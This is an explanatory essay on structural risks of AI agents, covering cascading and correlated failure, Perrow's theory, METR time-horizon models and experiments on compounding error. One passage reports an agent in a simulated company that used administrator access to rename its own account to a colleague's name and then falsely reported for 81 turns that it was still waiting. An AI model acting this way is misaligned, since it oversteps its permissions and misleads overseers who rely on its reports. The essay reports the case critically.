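# Structural risks of agentic AI: what research has documented and what remains unmeasured

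## What structural risk means for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that works on a task in repeated steps, choosing an action and reading the result before choosing the next. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context, calls tools such as a web browser or a payment system, stores state between steps and determines when the agent stops. A run is one execution of a task from first step to last, and a trace is the stored record of the run's messages, actions and results.

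Agents also work in teams. Suppose a company uses three agents to handle its supplier invoices. One is an orchestrator, which assigns work to the other two and collects their results. It sends each invoice to a reader, which enters the amount in a ledger, and then tells a payer to pay the amount in the ledger. The team's topology, meaning which agents pass information to which others, is nearly a straight line here. Now suppose the reader misses the decimal point on an invoice for €1,250.00 and enters €125,000. The payer checks its payment order against the ledger, finds that they match, and sends the money. The orchestrator finds a completed payment and a matching entry, and closes the task.

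Structural risk arises from how steps, agents and systems connect, and a test of one part alone can miss it. In the invoice case, the payer performs perfectly when the ledger is correct. A test of the reader would find occasional misreadings, perhaps at a rate the company would accept from a clerk, but it would not show that nothing catches a misreading before the payment reaches the bank. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of earlier technological disasters to AI, makes the stronger claim that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The invoice case is milder because the reader did make a mistake.

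Nobody in the story meant harm. This distinguishes structural risk from misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Google DeepMind (2025) treats misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks as four separate areas and focuses mostly on the first two. In practice, the categories overlap. If a fraudster sent the company a false invoice, the false figure could reach the bank by the same route as the honest mistake. Experiments in which researchers deliberately plant bad information, as an attacker would, can therefore also bear on structural risk.

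The term "structural risk" has an older and wider meaning in AI governance. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting all risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories consider only the last step in a causal chain. They proposed a third perspective, structure, which considers how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, and how those incentives shape the technology in turn. One of their examples is Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

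Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would stay roughly the same if one actor behaved differently. Structural risk in the engineering sense meets a weaker version of that test. A better reader would have prevented the error in this payment, but the next wrong entry, whatever its source, would still go through unchecked. Arms races and job losses are structural risks only in the wider sense.

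### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault, which ordinary speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time. The reader's weakness with decimal points is a fault, the €125,000 in the ledger is an error, and the payment is a failure. Many errors never lead to a failure, as when a bookkeeper corrects the ledger before payment day, so a study that counts agents' mistakes does not show how many of them caused harm.

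The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Considered as its own system, the reader has already failed once it hands over a wrong amount, and that amount is an external fault for the payer. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can do harm only if the receiving system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. The payer's vulnerability is that it never opens the invoice. A cascade, a failure that spreads from one agent or system to others, therefore needs both a bad input and a receiver that cannot reject it, and designers can work on either.

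Compounding error happens within a single run, when an early mistake makes later steps more likely to go wrong. Say an agent's early mistake throws off a supplier's total. At the end of the month, the agent notices that the total doesn't add up and changes three correct entries to make it fit. This is worse than the risk of separate mistakes in a long task, because the first mistake causes the others.

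Correlated failure means that several agents fail on the same inputs because they share a model, data or instructions. Suppose a company has three agents check every invoice, and each misreads one in twenty. If their mistakes were independent, all three would misread the same invoice about once in 8,000. If all three run on the same model and misread the same faint decimal points, the figure could be close to one in twenty, and the two extra agents would add almost no protection. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early paper on agents from an AI laboratory, already gave correlated failures their own section.

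The classical vocabulary fits agents well enough, but some of the classical remedies do not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which counts the harness as part of the agent, describes three difficulties. First, when an ordinary payment program retries a request, it sends the same request with the same identifying key, so the bank can discard the duplicate. An agent writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key. Second, integrity checks confirm that a stored item is intact, but an intact item can still be wrong, as the €125,000 was. Third, restoring the agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment it has already made.

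Wang and colleagues also describe a structural failure in an agent working alone. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the office chat, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. Wang and colleagues argue that no single step is a familiar model error and that the damage comes from how the steps connect. This explanation fits the waiting better than the renaming, which was outside the agent's authorised actions and which a simple permission check could have blocked.

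### Perrow's normal accidents

Much writing about agents borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) restates his argument that small local failures are inevitable in a complex system, and that in some systems they occasionally cascade and bring down the whole. Two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to such cascades. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a guide to the book, defines interactive complexity as unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible sequences of interaction between parts. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. "Normal" means that such accidents follow from the system's own design, not that they are frequent.

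For an agent failure to count as a normal accident in Perrow's sense, at least two failures would have to interact in a way the designers had not foreseen. The invoice case does not qualify, because a single misreading passes through a series of steps that any accountant could have mapped in advance. The interaction would also have to happen too fast for anyone to intervene, and a one-day hold on large payments would be enough to prevent that. Finally, the people in charge would have to have tried hard to play safe. Perrow applies this last condition strictly, and denies that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents because management failures caused them, while complexity and coupling only contributed.

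Perrow (2011) at first cited Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that normal accidents bring about. By the end of 2012, the plant's operator had admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow created the theory of normal accidents, and even he changed his classification once the record came out, so nobody should expect to classify an agent failure from a short news report.

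India's chief economic adviser argues in an opinion piece for Mint that networks of agents have both of Perrow's properties in acute form, because their possible interactions are too many to list and a corrupted memory file affects every later session. This description of the hazard is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from an exercise in which 20 researchers spent two weeks deliberately trying to break a handful of agents, whereas Perrow's definition requires that everyone was trying to keep the system safe. The piece also cites the 2008 financial crisis as the model case of compliant parts producing a catastrophe, but Perrow himself argues that firms ignored warnings for years because they were making so much money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more careful claim that Perrow's theory gives a basis for examining a deployment, but that applying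 it requires an account of the particular interactions involved.

Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so a period without accidents, however long, can't disprove it. The theory is more useful in practice for the remedy Perrow recommends, which is to build systems from modules so that a failure in one module stays there and engineers can test each module separately.

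### How widely agents are in use

Large teams of agents are still unusual in business. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, summarised by Inc. Russia, about 15% reported using several coordinated agents at scale, 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a small number. Coding agents are more established. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own coding agent averaged 20 hours a week with it.

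*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a case at the upper end of what is possible, in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2, and in a formal proof a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents directed by a researcher had produced the first such proof in September, in 11 days. The new team took 28.7 hours without a researcher directing it. One lead agent and 999 helpers had to work out their own division of labour. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, 47 smaller results from the earlier project and a shared database.

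According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead agent set up five database tables in the first ten minutes to distribute tasks, plans and notes. After about 27 minutes, it set aside 47 statements that the helpers thought too hard and moved nearly all of them to ten other statements. The hardest part, a result that one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion, eventually occupied about 750 helpers, who split it into 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep.

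Perrow would have recognised the design as modular. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and no proof counted until the proof-checking language Lean had accepted it, so a wrong proof went no further. Most office work has no comparable check, and no program can certify that €125,000 is what the supplier meant. The project also had structural problems. Early attempts at the September proof failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. When the researchers later put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk or processor, a problem that a trial with one agent would probably not have revealed.

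### Kinds of evidence, and who produces it

Researchers study these risks in several ways, and the invoice team can illustrate what each could establish. A mathematical model uses how often invoices are misread and how often someone catches the mistake to calculate how often a wrong payment goes out. The calculation can be correct even if both rates are guesses.

In a controlled experiment, a researcher puts wrong figures into half of the ledgers, chosen at random, and compares the payments. A difference shows that the wrong figures changed what those agents paid on that task. The experiment does not show how often ledgers are wrong in real companies, because the researcher set the error rate.

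Analysts of recorded failures work backwards through the trace of a run that went wrong. They might follow a wrong payment from the bank back to the invoice, which can show where the error entered and who might have caught it. A collection made up only of failures cannot provide a base rate, meaning how often an event happens per run, per action or per deployed agent. Usage data from deployed systems could provide one, but only if someone notices and logs the failures, because a wrong payment that nobody spots is recorded as a success. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they usually don't count the times it did not. Surveys record what experts expect or what managers say they do, which is useful mainly where nobody has measured anything.

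Access to this evidence is uneven. The laboratories that build the models hold many traces of real use, and they also sell the product. University groups often depend on data that others release. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, for example, used two public collections of failed runs. Governments mostly contribute guidance, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Security vendors and consultancies publish a lot, mainly about attacks.

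Money may explain that last emphasis. In *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a Bloomberg column that the security expert Bruce Schneier republished on his website, Lichfield (2025) observes that a web search for the risks of agentic AI turns up mostly advice on defending against hostile agents or one's own agents going rogue. Lichfield considers these the most lucrative risks rather than the most likely. In this account, organisations will pay to protect themselves, and most of the reports come from firms competing for their business. Preventing failures that spread across many organisations is a job for governments, which at the time had barely begun to discuss it in public. The column gives no funding figures, so the claim about money is an informed impression. Governments have since made a little progress. TechInformed reported that the six agencies' guidance names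 structural risks as one of its five areas of concern, alongside privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, and accountability.

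## Mathematical models of compounding error

### Independent steps

The simplest model of a long task treats it as a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 90% and 37%. For 99% of 1,000-step runs to finish without an error, an agent could make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

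The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that the agent never repairs a mistake, and that every mistake ruins the run. None of these assumptions fully holds in real work. Agents and people correct some mistakes in time, and others, such as a misspelt street name, would probably do no harm.

The formula p^N assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and dependence between them can change the result substantially. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong in one run out of 100, because someone gave it an outdated price list, and makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average success rate per step is 99%. If errors were independent, about 37% of its 100-step runs would succeed, but 99% do. Wang and colleagues therefore treat p^N only as a baseline, and note that dependence can also push the success rate below it.

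The chance of getting through N steps can be written more generally as the product (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N), where λᵢ is the hazard rate at step i, the chance that a run fails at that step if it has not failed before. If the hazard rate is constant, the product is p^N, where p = 1 − λ is the chance of succeeding at each step. If errors compound, the hazard rate rises after a mistake. The empirical question is therefore how the hazard rate changes over the course of a task.

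Few researchers have worked on mathematical models of compounding error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys the literature on agents that carry out long tasks. Of the first 1,419 papers collected for it, only 10 dealt mainly with the theory of why long tasks fail or with the oversight of long-running agents. The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

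### METR's time horizon

Most of these models use data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. This avoids counting an agent's steps, which is awkward because one agent may write a program in one go while another needs twenty edits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, a measure based on these task lengths. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

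METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as human time grows. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

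The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could establish its upper limit. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

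METR published its newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated collection of tasks includes much longer ones, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one human working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023.

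METR counts only coherent tasks, so by its definition a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same applies to a reader agent that enters a thousand invoices. A long time horizon does little to predict whether all thousand entries are correct, and p^N, despite its faults, is closer to the right model.

### The half-life model and its revision

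Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation for why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, its success rate decays exponentially with task length. Its 50% time horizon is then its half-life, as in radioactive decay. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

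The model gives the chance of completing a task of length t as S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50), where T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The predicted success rate for an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Ord took the model's rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

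The mathematical model fit the AI systems of the time fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four to one, compared with the predicted three to one. Ord thought the difference was within the noise, but he had not run a formal statistical comparison and asked for one. The fit is much worse for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly eleven to one.

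Humans never fitted the model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave a success rate of 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the task doubles in length instead of squaring it. The true gap is larger than the one it reports.)

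In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change of mind to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one parameter, k, to the half-life model:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the Weibull curve is identical to the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Because the Weibull curve includes the half-life model as a special case, it had to fit at least as well, and a better fit alone would have proved little. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for humans. As models improved, k barely changed, and the gains came from a lower hazard throughout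 the task.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would complete a 40-hour task 6% of the time if k is 1, as in the half-life model, and 20% of the time if k is 0.6. The half-life model therefore underestimates success rates on long tasks. The human value of k, 0.37, also explains the puzzling result on the 12-hour tasks, since the formula then gives a success rate of 22%.

Data from ordinary work also show success rates falling more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Under the half-life model, the second figure should be the square of the first, or 21%. With k at 0.6, it should be 31%.

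The curves are based on whether each run succeeded, not on when it went wrong, and the falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. They therefore don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look like a falling hazard even if the hazard were constant within each task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2.5 hours. The agent then succeeds on 45% of ten-hour tasks and 25% of 40-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the ten-hour result with a single half-life would predict only 4% success on 40-hour tasks.

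METR's results show that a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in that analysis, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six successes in six attempts would happen once in 64. Whether GPT-5 succeeded depended much more on which task it faced than on luck during the run.

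### Task length as difficulty

Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the same data without a hazard rate. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one, and Hilton assumes that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. In this toy model, the agent and the task each draw random numbers from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if it draws the highest number. If the agent draws m numbers and the task draws n, each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent succeeds with probability m/(m + n). A Bradley–Terry model gives a chess player's probability of beating an opponent in the same form, and here the task is the opponent.

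If a task's number of draws is proportional to its length, the formula for the success rate becomes T50/(T50 + t). An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would then complete a 40-hour task 10/50, or 20%, of the time. The Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gave the same figure. Two different accounts of why agents fail can therefore lead to the same prediction over most of the range for which data exist.

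Hilton's model makes the testable prediction that the slope of METR's fitted curves, in suitable units, should be close to 1 for every agent. Hilton ran METR's code and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were a little below 1, as expected if the estimates of human time are noisy. Humans were again the exception, with a slope of 0.56.

Hilton concedes that the half-life model leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that the hardest-subtask model leaves out failures on the easier subtasks. In a reply, Ord called the half-life model a first approximation that he expected a better model to replace. He suggested modeling a task as a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, with the two existing models as extreme cases. Hilton thought the data were too noisy to fit such a complex model.

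Newer work supports the view that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per minute of human time, under which a 30-minute task would carry ten times the exposure of a 3-minute one. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models, a much bigger difference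 than the one between two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Which account is correct affects how a designer should guard against errors. Frequent checks throughout a run are worthwhile if risk builds up minute by minute. But if one hard subtask usually decides the outcome, most of those checks would find nothing wrong, and a company would do better to identify that subtask and give it to a person.

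### The uncertain 99% horizon

A 50% success rate is too low for tasks such as paying suppliers, and much useful work requires at least 99%. The models' predictions differ widely at that level. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, while the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises predicted success on tasks longer than that horizon and reduces it on shorter ones.

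| Model, for a 50% horizon of 10 hours | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (k = 1) | 93% | 6% | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 20% | 30 seconds |
| Weibull, humans (k = 0.37) | 74% | 31% | 0.4 seconds |
| Hilton's hardest subtask | 91% | 20% | 6 minutes |

The formula fits the middle of the data but is unreliable at the extremes, so the last column should be treated with caution. The human row shows the problem. Its last entry is 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than any real task, and a professional who can complete ten hours of difficult programming half the time can surely be trusted with a one-minute job.

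METR uses a log-logistic curve, a more flexible relative of Hilton's formula. Ord reports that it fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. For the agent in the table, that would be about 10 minutes, close to the figure from the half-life model Ord had abandoned. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering any data, but calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". That seems right, and such a preference shouldn't count for much when the two estimates differ by a factor of 20.

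More data would help, but they are hard to collect. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human completion times are hard to measure. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Estimating a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent runs at a single task length, while METR's usual evaluation has about 1,000 runs across all lengths.

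METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the essay version of the half-life paper, points out that lowering the hazard by the same factor at every moment lengthens every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. The nearly constant k suggests that models have improved in this way. If they continue to, the ratios between horizons would stay the same. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would then reach a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under the half-life model, and about three years after it under the Weibull curve.

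Even the 80% horizon is unreliable outside the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses company data to estimate 80% horizons for research work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours on METR's benchmark earlier that year. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. The company figures are also imperfect because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and the essay adjusts the OpenAI estimate upwards to allow for this.

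### A model with recovery

Unlike these curves, a model described by Wang and colleagues allows an agent to correct its mistakes. It has three states. A run is clean when it contains no error, contaminated when it contains an error that has not yet caused a failure, and failed once the damage is irreversible. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. If r is 0 and b is 1, every error causes failure one step later, so the model reduces to p^N apart from that delay.

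At each step after a contamination, the run fails with probability b, recovers with probability r, or stays contaminated with probability 1 − r − b and faces the same odds again. Adding up the chances of failure at the first step, the second, and so on gives b/(b + r), provided the run lasts long enough to fail or recover. If each step introduces a contamination with probability q, the overall risk per step is roughly q × b/(b + r), so a designer can reduce it by preventing errors, which lowers q, or by catching them, which raises r.

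Suppose a bookkeeping agent works through 100 steps, with a 3% chance at each step of entering a wrong figure in the ledger. While a wrong figure remains, each step has a 5% chance of sending a payment that relies on it. If nobody corrects the ledger, only 11% of runs finish without a wrong payment, and more than half of those still have a wrong figure in the ledger. If the agent instead has a 25% chance at each step of noticing and correcting a wrong figure, that figure leads to a wrong payment only one time in six (0.05/0.30), and 64% of runs finish without one. Without correction, the agent would have to cut its error rate to a sixth, from 3% to 0.5%, to do about as well (67%).

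A company can also slow the damage down. If it holds payments for a while, so that b falls from 5% to 1% while the rate of correction stays at 25%, then 90% of runs finish without a wrong payment. The delay works only because somebody uses the time to check, and does not by itself make the agent more accurate.

The three-state model predicts a different hazard pattern from the one in METR's data. In the model, a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard starts at zero and rises to a steady level. A rising hazard corresponds to a Weibull k above 1, but the measured values are well below 1. Compounding error is therefore unlikely to be the main influence on METR's curves. It could still be common within individual runs, because differences in difficulty between tasks lower k and would hide its effect.

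Wang and colleagues chose illustrative values for q, r and b in their model rather than estimating them from real runs. They also held these values constant, although experiments suggest that mistakes in an agent's own history make further mistakes more likely. The recovery rate, r, may be low in practice, since no response in the 95 failed runs they analysed fully removed the error. Estimating it would also require data from successful runs, including a record of every mistake the agents made and corrected.

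## Experiments on single agents over long tasks

### Errors planted in the history

In the three-state model of recovery, an agent's error rate is assumed to stay the same after a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To measure only execution, meaning the ability to carry out a known plan, they built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

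The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first addition right nearly every time. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without one.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues measured this by checking only whether the model had correctly added the new number to the total it last reported, so an old mistake did not count against it twice. Two plausible reasons for the decline were that the conversation was getting longer and that it was filling up with the model's own errors.

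To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any decline had to come from length. Smaller models did decline, while very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in the very large models. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest that it happens because language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

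This is the clearest experimental evidence for compounding error in a single run, because the researchers planted the earlier mistakes themselves.

The Qwen3 models resisted the effect in "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Recalculating works well in this task because all the words are still in the conversation and the model can add them up again, but it would not help an agent that has already sent a wrong payment.

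Other remedies helped less. Step-by-step reasoning in ordinary models did not remove the effect. When told to recheck the previous total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner and they then did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better. This suits the task because each addition needs only the latest total, whereas an agent that pays invoices has to know which ones it paid last week.

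### Whether newer models resist it

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures have little bearing on self-conditioning, because a single answer has no earlier turns for the researchers to corrupt.

Later work suggests that reasoning does not give full protection. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), researchers left failed attempts at a problem in a reasoning model's context and asked for a new solution. The failed attempts made similar errors more likely in the new ones. The effect was strongest in smaller open models, but frontier models also got worse. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, got worse when it repeatedly revised its own work. Telling models that the earlier draft was wrong did not generally stop them from repeating its structure.

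The two results may be compatible. The Qwen3 models were given wrong totals, which contain no argument to imitate, while the models in *Contextual Drag* were given whole lines of faulty reasoning. If this explains the difference, agents may be prone to imitating earlier faulty reasoning, because their context usually holds plans and explanations as well as results.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related pattern in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers, either a user's or their own. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated an error already in the conversation. Some repetition would happen by chance, since a question with four options has only three wrong ones. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including incorrect ones, so a harness that requests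 human help only when the model's confidence is low might not request it.

Researchers have therefore only partly tested newer models. *Contextual Drag*, from February 2026, predates the strongest current models, and the 75% figure applies only to open-weight models. Neither result comes from an agent using tools to carry out its own long task.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But a loop can have other causes, such as a search tool that never returns the right item. To establish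 that self-conditioning caused these failures, researchers would have to rerun the tasks with the early mistakes removed.

### Longer versions of the same task

Keeping a running total tests one ability, but real tasks also require planning and involve different kinds of steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took ordinary benchmark tasks and made them longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, counts the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes eight.

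HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent cannot skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. Breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one, so the agent must also check that work on one part has not disturbed another. The researchers used depth mainly for operating-system and database tasks, and breadth mainly for websites and a simulated robot. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four settings and collected more than 3,100 traces from over 700 tasks.

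On web, operating-system and database tasks, success held steady or declined slowly as the tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening on the web tasks and later on the other two. On the robot tasks, success fell steeply from the start. Except on the robot tasks, the gap between the two models narrowed once both were failing most of the time, so a test at that length would be little help in choosing which model to buy.

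If an agent's success rate falls slowly at first and then collapses as tasks get longer, its risk of failure at each step is not constant, because a constant risk would make the success rate fall fastest at the start. Mistakes may be compounding, or the added steps may be harder than the original ones, and the shape of the curve alone cannot show which. When several tasks are joined into one, the natural baseline is the product of the success rates on the separate tasks, which is 51% for three tasks at 80% each. Only a rate well below that baseline would show that joining the tasks hurt performance.

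Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. They attributed 72.5% to problems that arise as the agent works, such as bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated errors, and the other 27.5% to limits in the agent's design, including lost memory and unfounded assumptions. In their example of accumulated errors, a database agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table and then builds every later analysis on it, which inflates all the results. In another example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments data, and much later the agent proposes to delete an index on the payments tables, even though the instruction is still in its context.

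These percentages are less certain than the decimals suggest. On a sample of 40 failed runs, agreement between two human experts was 0.61 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement between the automated judge and one human was 0.84. A run can also belong to several categories. For example, a forgotten instruction may lead to a bad plan.

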